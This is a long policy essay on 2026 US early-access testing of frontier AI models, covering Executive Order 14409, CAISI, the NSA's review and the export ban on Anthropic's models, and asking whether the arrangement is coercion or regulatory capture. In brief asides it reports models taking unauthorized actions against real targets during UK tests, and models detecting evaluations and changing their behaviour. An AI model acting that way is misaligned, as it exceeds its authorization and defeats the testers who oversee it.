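Suppose an official tells a developer that it may sell its model abroad if it lets the government test the model first. This is an offer, much like a plea bargain, if the government may properly forbid the sale, but a threat if the developer has a right to sell. People who think nobody should sell an untested model that can hack hospitals will therefore judge the proposal differently from people who think of software as a form of speech.

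The moral baseline helps in judging whether the government has wronged a company, but what the company expected to happen if it refused is more useful for explaining why it agreed. A developer can give access out of fear even if the penalty it fears is legitimate or the official never meant to threaten it.

### Governing by threat

Officials can put pressure on companies without making a rule. In *Agency Threats* (2011), the legal scholar Tim Wu described how agencies use warning letters, speeches and private meetings to tell companies what they want and hint at what may happen if the companies don't comply. An American agency can give a warning in an afternoon, but to make a formal rule it usually has to publish a proposal, consider comments and be ready to defend the result in court.

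Wu defended the practice for industries that are changing quickly, where an agency that writes a binding rule too early is likely to get it wrong. Frontier AI fits that description well. But outsiders can't comment on a private warning, and a company that gives in has no formal decision to appeal.

In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, the president's AI task force, told developers to report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The warning doesn't specify a penalty, so developers have to guess what would happen if they didn't report an incident, and they may expect something worse than officials had planned.

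### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark that tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and a voluntary framework for sharing the models that do best on it, known in the order as "covered frontier models."

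The director of the NSA decides which models are covered after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. NIST, which houses CAISI, must be consulted on the overall design, but the order doesn't list it among those consulted on whether a particular model is covered. The law firm Ropes & Gray called it significant that the order chose an intelligence agency over a civilian body like NIST.

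Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with what the order calls "other trusted partners". The two choose those partners together. The order doesn't define them, but it separately directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate.

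Some reports, such as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, describe this as access before public release, but the order counts the days before trusted partners get the model. If a developer gave the government 30 days and then let trusted partners use the model for another 20, officials would have it 50 days before the public. But the order sets a maximum of 30 days and no minimum, so a developer that handed over its model three days before the partners got it would still comply with the order's text.

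A draft of the order that circulated in May reportedly provided for 90 days of early access, while the industry reportedly wanted 14. The final figure is much closer to what the companies wanted, although the comparison is fair only if all three periods end at the same point. Reports disagreed about whether the draft would have made access mandatory, but the signed order clearly makes it voluntary. The companies also had some bargaining power, since they got the government to shorten its request by two months.

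Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This prevents officials from using the framework as the legal basis for a licensing system, but Section 5 preserves their powers under other laws and adds that the order gives nobody a right they could enforce in court. A developer that received a demand under export law, for example, couldn't use the order to resist it.

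### The directive of June 12

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic, which had released its model Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. On June 12 the company received a letter citing national security that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it cut access to powerful AI models*. Axios reported that the letter came from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department also runs CAISI.

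American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so such an order can apply to a company's own foreign staff. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying. It presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

By June 18 the White House and Anthropic were drafting a joint framework for assessing security risks, according to a timeline in the Miami Herald. The restrictions lasted more than two weeks, and at first only some access returned. By late July, UK AISI was testing Mythos 5, so at least some foreigners could use it again.

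The government may have had good reasons. Mythos 5 was very capable at hacking, and it later took unauthorized actions against real targets in the British tests. But banning foreign nationals is an odd way to deal with a model that misbehaves, since the model can misbehave just as badly when Americans use it. The ban makes more sense if officials feared that a foreign power would use the models or learn from them.

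Five Democratic senators weren't satisfied with the explanation. In a letter to the White House before an August 4 industry meeting, they questioned the basis for the restrictions and asked how officials evaluated models, according to 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. They wanted clear, public rules instead of ad hoc instructions that kept changing.

The talks that began around June 18 show why the baseline matters. The terms discussed are not public, but suppose officials had proposed to restore Fable 5 if Anthropic agreed to more testing. That would have been an offer compared with June 17, when the model was switched off, but part of a threat compared with June 11, when customers were using it. If only the predictive baseline counted, officials could turn any threat into an offer by imposing the penalty first and proposing to lift it later.

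The moral baseline avoids that problem but requires judging whether the ban was justified. If the models were too dangerous for foreigners to use, Anthropic had no right to sell them abroad, and officials were free to set conditions for lifting the ban. If the danger was slight or the real aim was to punish the company, any conditions were coercive. The government hasn't published the evidence behind the letter, so outsiders can't tell which is true.

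### Deciding before and after June 12

In early June, developers deciding whether to give early access had just read an order that said it did not require licensing. Most could reasonably have seen the invitation as an offer they could refuse with little risk, and judged early access on its other merits, such as the technical help they might get.

Anthropic had more reason to worry. After a contract dispute, the Pentagon issued a statement labeling it a supply-chain risk. In *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Duffy called the statement "a power play aimed at destroying the company". Other developers could have attributed this to a dispute that didn't involve them.

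After June 12, every developer knew that the government could force a commercial model off the market within a day. They probably expected worse consequences than before if they refused to give early access, even though the text of the order hadn't changed and no official needed to repeat the invitation more harshly.

Fear of a ban gives a developer a reason to share its models only if sharing them makes a ban less likely. Suppose early access costs the developer $10 million and a ban would cost it $200 million. If access lowers the chance of a ban from 10% to 4%, it saves $12 million on average, which is more than it costs. If the chance is 10% either way, access saves nothing, no matter how much a ban would cost.

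Anthropic was giving the government early access both when the Pentagon cut it off and when the ban came, so access doesn't seem to offer much protection. The company can't have been punished for staying out of the new framework, because officials had until August 1 to design it. Anthropic might have been treated even worse without its record of cooperation, but there is no way to check this.

A developer might still have concluded that it should show officials its models earlier and ask for their views before launch. A ban imposed three days after a public release is more disruptive than an objection raised a month before. On this view, early access would give the company time to learn what officials disliked and change its plans, though it wouldn't win any leniency.

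OpenAI's behavior later that month fits this explanation. 高 reports that, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners, and officials had to approve access case by case. This went beyond Executive Order 14409, which has the developer and the government choose partners together, and it happened more than a month before the framework was ready. According to 高, OpenAI was forced to do this.

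The timing suggests that the action against Anthropic made OpenAI more willing to agree. But OpenAI might have restricted GPT-5.6 anyway, since it had its own worries about what the models could do and may be blamed for the damage if it releases a dangerous one. A government request also gives OpenAI a good explanation for customers who have to wait.

All five developers with CAISI agreements had signed them by June 12, so fear of a repeat of that day's events can't explain why they began to cooperate. It better explains why none of them is known to have left, and why a developer might now agree to requests that go beyond its agreement. When the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to let American officials test new models before the British did, both companies had reason to consider what had happened in June.

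### The unpublished framework

In late July, as officials were finishing the framework, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed "whether it is truly voluntary after all" among the open questions. The framework's text might have settled this, but the government has kept it secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that when a White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was complete, the administration would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it.

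The next day, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, went to the White House to review the framework. 高 reports that the details were disclosed only to the companies that attended, and that the participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle them. It was therefore unclear how final the framework was. The White House also had not put any single official in charge.

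The framework applied only to closed models, which customers use through the developer's systems. Trump's advisers told the companies that the government would not ask for voluntary tests of open-weight models for now. Officials can't limit who uses an open-weight model once its weights are public, so testing before release is, if anything, more important than it is for closed models. This makes the exemption hard to justify on security grounds alone.

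On September 10, CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right had called for the framework's release. There is no public list of the developers that have joined. Companies that attended the August meeting did not necessarily agree to anything, and the agreements with CAISI are separate from the framework.

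Lawyers expected companies to feel obliged to take part. Ropes & Gray argued in June that a voluntary program tends to become a "de facto" standard of care, the level of caution expected of a responsible company, once most of an industry joins. If a model later helped criminals attack a hospital, the hospital's lawyers could ask why the developer had skipped a test that its competitors accepted. A judge or jury might find that persuasive even though the test was voluntary.

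Pressure to give access would come from courts, insurers and customers, even without a threat from an official, and it would grow as more developers joined. The first company to take part has a fairly free choice, but the last has to explain why it is the only exception. Ropes & Gray warned that companies that stay out may face informal pressure and damage to their reputations.

The secrecy of the benchmark adds to the pressure. As the firm pointed out, developers may not know in advance whether a model crosses the threshold. A developer that wants to avoid trouble will therefore submit any model that might be covered, including some that aren't. If the threshold were published, the developer could test the model itself and not submit it if the score was low.

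Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told 高 that the result is a system of "soft compliance". She thinks that once the White House decides a model is a national security risk, its developer cannot realistically refuse, whatever the program is called. The events of June 12 support her view. But her point applies to models that officials already consider dangerous, and a developer with a less capable model may have much more freedom.

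The NSA may have been exercising more control than any public document suggests. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported in early December that the agency examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slowed them down. VandeHei compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. The article doesn't name the models or explain what would have happened if their developers had released them anyway. If it is right, the review has come to resemble the preclearance that Section 3(c) explicitly does not authorize.

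### The case for secrecy and speed

The government has good reasons to classify the benchmark. A useful test of hacking ability might include vulnerabilities that nobody has fixed yet, and publishing it would give attackers a list of targets. The threshold could also reveal which attacks the NSA finds hardest to defend against. A developer that knew the questions could also train its model to fail them, making the model seem safer than it was.

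Speed is another argument for an informal system. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, had Mythos 5 by June and released Mythos 5.1 in September. If an agency had proposed a formal rule in response to the first model, it might still have been reading the comments when the third came out. Wu thought threats were better than rules in this situation. Officials can change an informal request as soon as they learn something new.

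These arguments justify keeping the test questions secret, and perhaps the threshold, but not the terms of the program. The government could publish how long a review takes, who makes the decision, how a developer can object and what happens if it refuses, without helping hackers. It has already published the 30-day limit. VandeHei, who otherwise praised the government's handling of the encryption problem as "smart, proactive thinking", found it unclear why officials kept the heavier regulation quiet.

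Published terms would also make the program more voluntary. A company that knew the consequences of refusing could weigh them against the drawbacks of giving access. If refusing had no consequences, the government could say so, which would make it awkward to impose any later.

### The request to pause cryptography research

In December 2026, reports of another request let outsiders see whether leading developers could say no. Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and told the government about them. The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The NSA had made the request weeks earlier, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal,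 2026).

The account rests on unnamed sources, although VandeHei also reported that the administration had asked for a pause. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work, and that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. On December 8 the NSA disputed the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced no pause. They called testing their models' cryptographic abilities "best practice" and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. If the NSA did ask for a pause, the companies were politely disagreeing with it in public.

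But the companies also gave the government much of what it would have wanted. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and added safeguards against using the models to develop new attacks. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, and they consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when.

Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had been more open about an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. It gave the American government and industry partners advance copies, then published papers with the technical details. Pressure may not explain the difference, because the December weaknesses affected cryptography already in use. A careful researcher would be slower to publish those whether or not the NSA had asked.

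The companies' internal decisions are also hard to interpret. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break cryptography. Faisal dates this to mid-November and reports that Chen warned a breakthrough could "melt the internet". Chen may have been acting on the NSA's request, but OpenAI also depends on encryption to protect its models and customers, so it had a strong reason to stop without being asked.

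Anthropic, however, published four papers on November 30 describing a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind newer encryption standards. If the NSA had made its request by then, the request evidently didn't stop all of the company's cryptography publications. The agency might have approved the papers, or its request might have covered only the unpublished weaknesses.

The companies were apparently able to publicly reject the idea of a general pause, and no penalty is known to have followed. This is some evidence that they could decline at least part of an NSA request. The evidence would be much stronger if either company had openly continued research that officials had specifically asked it to stop, or had published a finding against their wishes.

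The government responded to the joint statement by praising cooperation. The White House shared it online with a statement from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who leads the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton wrote that the companies must act responsibly "as they committed in the historic White House Accord", according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). He was citing the voluntary accord in a dispute about cryptography research, although none of its main steps concerned cryptography. A developer that signs a general promise gives officials a commitment to cite the next time it wants to refuse them.

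## Does early access amount to regulatory capture?

Critics of early access often worry that government testers who rely on a company's cooperation will end up serving the company. This would be a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers public rules or a public agency toward its own interest and away from the public's. If early access has this effect, a developer might offer it for that reason.

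### What counts as capture

Most accounts of capture start from the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. A government can give an industry money, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products or help fix prices. Stigler thought established companies would usually prefer protection from competitors to cash, because they would have to share a subsidy with every newcomer.

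One of Stigler's examples was the railroads' fight against trucks. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, he found that weight limits were looser in states where the average rail journey was longer and trucks were therefore less of a threat to the railroads.

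Early access is not much of a barrier to entry so far. If Stigler's theory applied to AI testing, developers would want compulsory tests expensive enough to keep start-ups out. CAISI's tests are voluntary. The unpublished framework under Executive Order 14409 may favor the companies that have seen it, but it exempts open-weight models, which include some of the cheapest competitors to those companies' models.

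Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, reviewed the research that followed Stigler. He describes a broad sense of capture, which covers any influence by special interests on what the state does, and a narrow sense, in which regulated companies manipulate the agencies that are supposed to control them. Companies can do this without bribes, because officials may hope for a job in the industry, rely on information that companies choose to give them, or fear that companies will retaliate. A government tester could be open to all of these influences.

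The broad sense of capture covers almost any successful lobbying, even lobbying that improves a law. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets a higher standard. It requires that regulation be "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the industry's, and that the industry caused this on purpose. Anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest is, specifically enough to be proved wrong. They should then show that policy moved away from it and that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change, because an industry can benefit from a policy without having captured the regulator.

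Carpenter and Moss illustrate the problem with a letter from 1892. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that the commission overseeing the railroads satisfied "the popular clamor" for supervision, but that this supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Scholars have often cited the letter as evidence that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the matter expected.

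In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI asked California to accept an agreement with CAISI as compliance with the state's AI safety rules. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the blogger nomadsvagabonds called this "regulatory capture" because the agreement would have replaced California's requirements, whereas harmonizing the two would only have removed duplicate paperwork. The letter is good evidence of what OpenAI wanted, but California granted very little of it, so this was at most a failed attempt at capture.

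Several ordinary relationships can look like capture from outside. OpenAI is lobbying when it sends the White House a proposal, which officials can reject. It was cooperating with UK AISI when their teams met weekly to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards. Testers also depend on developers for information about how a model works, but that doesn't mean developers control them, just as patients don't control the doctors who depend on them for information. And sometimes the state directs the industry, as when, on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models. A department controlled by the industry would be very unlikely to do that to one of the industry's largest companies, though one controlled by a rival of Anthropic's might.

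The theory is also awkward to apply to CAISI and UK AISI because neither makes or enforces rules. A developer could influence what they test, what they tell other officials and what they publish. It might gain more if legislators decided, because of the tests, that they didn't need a law. Carpenter and Moss call it "corrosive capture" when an industry gets regulation weakened or removed. A possible example they give is federal banking agencies overriding state mortgage laws before the financial crisis.

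### The 2024 interviews

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. They asked which outcomes would count as capture, which companies were influencing policy and how. The experts mostly worried that the industry would bring about weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that pursued some goals at the expense of others. These fears are closer to corrosive capture than to the barriers against newcomers that Stigler described.

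In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers pay attention to. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying, and 10 mentioned academic capture, in which companies influence researchers, for instance by funding them. Nine mentioned information management, or control over what policymakers learn. Seven thought officials deferred to the industry because of its status, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

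Early access lets a developer influence what a government learns about a model, because the developer decides which version testers receive, when they receive it and which documents come with it. It might also affect which risks the government prioritizes, since a government that hears mainly about cyberattacks and biological weapons may neglect fraud or discrimination. But security agencies had their own reasons to put weapons first, so the choice of tests alone doesn't show that the industry influenced it.

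The figures count how many interviews raised each channel, but don't measure how often companies used it or whether it worked. The interviews also covered AI policy in general and took place before most of the American early-access agreements existed. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the study is a good guide to where to look for capture, but it can't establish that capture happened.

Wei and colleagues recommended building technical expertise in government and civil society, funding AI research and oversight independently of the industry, and strengthening transparency and ethics rules. They also recommended procedural safeguards and more access to policymakers for civil society groups. Early access complicates the first recommendation because officials become experts on frontier models partly by testing them, and they need the industry's cooperation to test unreleased ones.

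*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes a problem that independent funding wouldn't solve. Rost compares six kinds of oversight, from American courts' use of sentencing software to AI companies' voluntary commitments. If a company keeps its sentencing formula secret, a court could in principle order it to disclose it. But some recent AI models can detect that someone is testing them and behave differently, so even an honest tester with complete access could publish falsely reassuring results without any influence from the developer. Rost was the only person who rated the six cases, and presents the patterns as hypotheses.

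### The argument for capture

The charge against early access can be written as an argument with four premises:

1. Testers need developers' permission to examine unreleased models.
2. Testers who could lose that permission soften their findings or ask developers for less.
3. The public is worse off as a result.
4. Developers intend this or knowingly exploit it.

If all of these are true, early access comes close to regulatory capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. If testers are lenient but no developer intends or exploits their leniency, the testers have a conflict of interest that should be fixed, but they haven't been captured.

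### How far testers depend on developers

CAISI and UK AISI need developers' permission to test closed models before release, but they depend on developers less once a model is public. Anyone can test an open-weight model, and testers can use a closed one as ordinary customers, though only with its commercial safeguards in place.

CAISI and UK AISI are publicly funded, so they don't depend on developers for their budgets. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million because it counts half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. It reports that UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. Both accounts imply a UK AISI budget of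 roughly $80 million to $90 million, so they are consistent.

A small budget can make a tester more reliant on industry in other ways. In October 2026 Scale, a company that sells data to AI developers, published the benchmark DualChem through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The benchmark is meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. A supplier to the industry might leave out questions that would embarrass its customers, though outside chemists can check a published benchmark for gaps. Congress and the administration set CAISI's budget, and OpenAI has asked them to increase it.

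People also move between developers and the testing bodies. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI, and UK AISI recruited researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In the other direction, Elizabeth Kelly, who led the American institute when it signed its first agreements, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who obtained the first promises of early access as British prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025 and said he would give his pay to charity.

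Carpenter and Moss would want evidence that such moves had affected decisions. There is no public evidence that Kelly or Sunak treated developers leniently in the hope of a job, and Sunak's government asked for model weights that the companies refused to hand over. Someone who used to work for a developer may also know where its safeguards are weakest. An official who hopes to join a developer later is more worrying, because a harsh report could hurt their chances of being hired. Governments could reduce that risk by making testers wait before taking such jobs, but this might deter some of the few people qualified to do the testing.

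### Whether testers hold back

A tester might hold back even if no developer threatens it. Suppose a year of early access is worth 100 to UK AISI, and publishing an embarrassing finding would raise the chance of losing that access from 5% to 15%. The expected loss from publishing is then 10. If the institute weighs that loss against the public benefit, it will publish only those embarrassing findings whose benefit exceeds 10. The public will see the most alarming results but miss many of the moderately bad ones, so a few severe reports don't prove that a tester is holding nothing back.

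The best evidence that a government institute has held back is UK AISI's early reluctance to publish its results. The institute wanted to stay on good terms with developers, but it also had security reasons for not publishing.

But testers have published criticism of companies they depended on. In November 2024 the American and British institutes released a joint report on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its launch. The American institute found that publicly available jailbreaks usually got past the built-in safeguards it tested. Anthropic did not cut off either institute, and in 2025 it let both attack its new filters. UK AISI has since published the warning about Mythos and its account of the unauthorized actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in July 2026.

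Developers have published some of the testers' criticisms. Transformer notes that the documents released with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list multiple vulnerabilities found by UK AISI but none found by CAISI. This difference doesn't show whether CAISI went easy on the companies. CAISI may have found fewer vulnerabilities because it has a much smaller staff, or it may have reported its findings in a form that the companies couldn't publish.

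### Who stopped CAISI's reports

Amrith Ramkumar reported in The Wall Street Journal on June 9, 2026 that the White House was reining in CAISI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. CAISI could still evaluate models and share its work with other agencies. The pause came amid growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

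The Journal relied on unnamed sources, but later events support its account. In a June 26 letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), the Republican senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". By August, other members of Congress were asking about the missing reports. In November, ABC News reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

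It still publishes some material on methods. On November 24 it asked for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", or how much a model improves people's ability to do something, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Outsiders can therefore learn something about how the government thinks models should be tested, but much less about how particular models performed.

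Developers benefit from the pause if it keeps faults in their models private, but they don't seem to have asked for it. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI a week before the Journal's story. In the letter, Budd also points out that CAISI had published research on security weaknesses in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Those reports helped American companies against a competitor and did them no harm, so a developer in control of CAISI would probably have wanted the reports to continue.

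The pause was one of several changes that limited what testers could do or tell the public:

| Change | Who made it | Known role of developers |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI kept many early results private | The institute | Indirect, since it wanted to keep their cooperation |
| CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, lost his job after four days in April 2026 | The White House | None known; he had worked at Anthropic, and the administration's dislike of the company was partly to blame |
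| Details of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI disappeared from a government website in May 2026 | The Commerce Department | Unknown, since it gave no reason |
| CAISI paused its reports on models in June 2026 | White House officials | None known |
| CAISI officials began to report informally to a White House office in the fall of 2026 | The administration | None known |

*Sources: TIME for UK AISI's early results; Transformer for the changes of April and May; Gizmodo for June; ABC News for the fall.*

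UK AISI's early caution fits the charge of capture fairly well, because the institute was trying to keep the companies' cooperation. The American changes fit it badly, because they came from the government and included the removal of Burns, a former employee of a leading developer. The pause in reports also came only about a month after the government expanded its testing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the May agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

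Developers may still have influenced the White House in private. Critics told ABC News they feared that, under the new reporting arrangement, officials might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. Records of the government's dealings with developers could help show whether they did influence it, but the administration has declined to release key documents about its testing framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration had reached an agreement in September with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for information.

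If companies do have such influence, early access may have little to do with it. Transformer describes the June decision to block Mythos and Fable as the result of a struggle among people the president listens to, including cabinet members, his chief of staff and several business leaders. CAISI had apparently tested the model days earlier, but its evaluation seems to have made little difference. A company that can speak directly to the president's advisers has little reason to capture CAISI, a small testing office in the Commerce Department.

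### Harm and intent

Whether soft testing harms the public depends on what the public needs from testers. Arguably, it needs them to help developers fix dangerous faults before release and to warn people about any remaining danger in time for them to protect themselves.

Private reports can get faults fixed. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed many of the faults testers reported, and publishing those faults before they were fixed would have helped attackers. It is harder to inform customers through private reports. If CAISI learns that a model is easy to hijack, a hospital thinking of buying it has no way to find out. Keeping a fault private does the most harm when the developer has decided not to fix it, or has fixed it but customers are still running the old version.

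Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off if the government scrapped or completely replaced the regulation, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the regulation's benefits without eliminating them. Early access has led to repairs, so even if testers are too gentle, it is probably not strong capture. It could be strong capture if legislators gave up a more useful law because of the tests. But California passed SB 53 after a year of voluntary federal testing, and Congress had been reluctant to regulate AI for other reasons.

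The evidence of intent is mixed. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint would have let CAISI evaluate models but not block their release, which suits a company that wants testing without risking a launch. But OpenAI also gave UK AISI models without safeguards and internal documents, and Anthropic proposed letting the government block releases. Either move would have been unwise for a company that wanted weak testers. Friendly relations with testers also didn't protect either company from the FTC's subpoenas.

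There is no public record of a developer threatening to withdraw access over a critical finding, or asking a testing body to tone one down. Such conversations would be private, so the lack of a record is weak evidence that they never took place. But people who allege regulatory capture have to show that the industry acted on purpose, and so far they haven't. Britain's testers may have been too discreet because they depended on developers. In the United States, the government has done more to keep testers quiet than any developer is known to have.

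### Weak agencies and captured ones

A common defense of early access is that testers would know less without it. They would first see a closed model when customers did, and they wouldn't have internal documents like those UK AISI got from OpenAI. This is a good reason to prefer voluntary access to none, but a critic can agree and still want a law that gives testers access whether or not the developer likes their reports.

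An agency can also do poor work for reasons unrelated to industry influence. Executive Order 14409 makes the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) one of three agencies responsible for the classified benchmark. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute in New York, points out that the Trump administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The White House proposed cutting another $700 million from CISA's budget. If the benchmark turns out badly, these cuts would be a more obvious explanation than pressure from AI developers.

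Weakness and capture need different remedies. More money and staff would help a weak agency, but a captured one might use them to do more for the industry. Cutting ties with developers might free a captured agency, but it would leave an underfunded one with fewer models to examine and no additional staff. The two problems overlap if companies lobby to keep an agency weak, which would be a form of corrosive capture. OpenAI has publicly lobbied to strengthen CAISI.

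### A tester that doesn't need permission

Car safety is an example of testing that doesn't depend on the manufacturer's consent. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national safety standards. It generally buys the cars from dealers, so a carmaker angry about a bad rating can't keep its next model from NHTSA unless it stops selling the car to the public.

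NHTSA therefore doesn't depend on carmakers for access and has no reason to soften its findings to keep it. Publication also makes it easier to check whether its tests serve the public, because outside engineers can compare the ratings with injuries on the road. But carmakers may still lobby for weak standards.

Manufacturers can also cheat on a test they can't avoid. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognized emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. An AI model that notices a test and changes its behavior creates a similar problem, though its developer may not have intended the change.

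NHTSA's method wouldn't be enough for frontier AI, because the agency tests cars that are already on sale. Once people have copied an open-weight model, nobody can recall it the way a carmaker recalls a faulty car. To test models before release with the same independence, testers would need a legal right to obtain them from developers. The EU AI Office can already demand access, although no developer has confirmed giving it an unreleased model.

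Testers also need protection from their own government. The president can dismiss the transportation secretary, who oversees NHTSA, but federal law requires the secretary to give car buyers information on how well vehicles protect people in crashes. An official who wanted to stop publishing it altogether would have to ignore the law or persuade Congress to change it. CAISI had no comparable protection when White House officials told it to pause its reports.

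### Proposals for more independent testing

In the fall of 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group, published two proposals for making AI testing more independent. In the first, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh suggest a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, set minimum standards and assign an auditor to each developer. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support the system but wouldn't choose their auditors. The proposal relies on private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent.

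There is good evidence from another industry that this arrangement can work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

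Under the American proposal, unlike in the experiment, a developer with something to hide could decline to opt in. Congress could require the largest developers to participate. Auditing an AI model is also harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, and a second auditor may not be able to tell whether the first was dishonest or just used different tests. Still, audits through the clearinghouse would be more independent than those under the White House accord, which lets companies hire their own auditors.

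In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that in the government's classified testing, the director of the NSA helps set the standard for a covered frontier model and then decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict work for other clients, so they don't rely on developers' money. Security agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners, so that a hospital or a bank could see whether it qualifies.

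The research centers would be well protected from developers' influence but less protected from the government's. The Defense Department sponsors the centers and includes the NSA, so the assessors would be checking the work of their own sponsor's agency. They might well catch technical errors, but they couldn't publish classified findings if officials wanted to keep them secret.

Two proposals in Congress would strengthen CAISI. Transformer reports that the AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House rules then allowed. The draft Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million and move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to another department, because Commerce's mission to promote economic growth could conflict with safety.

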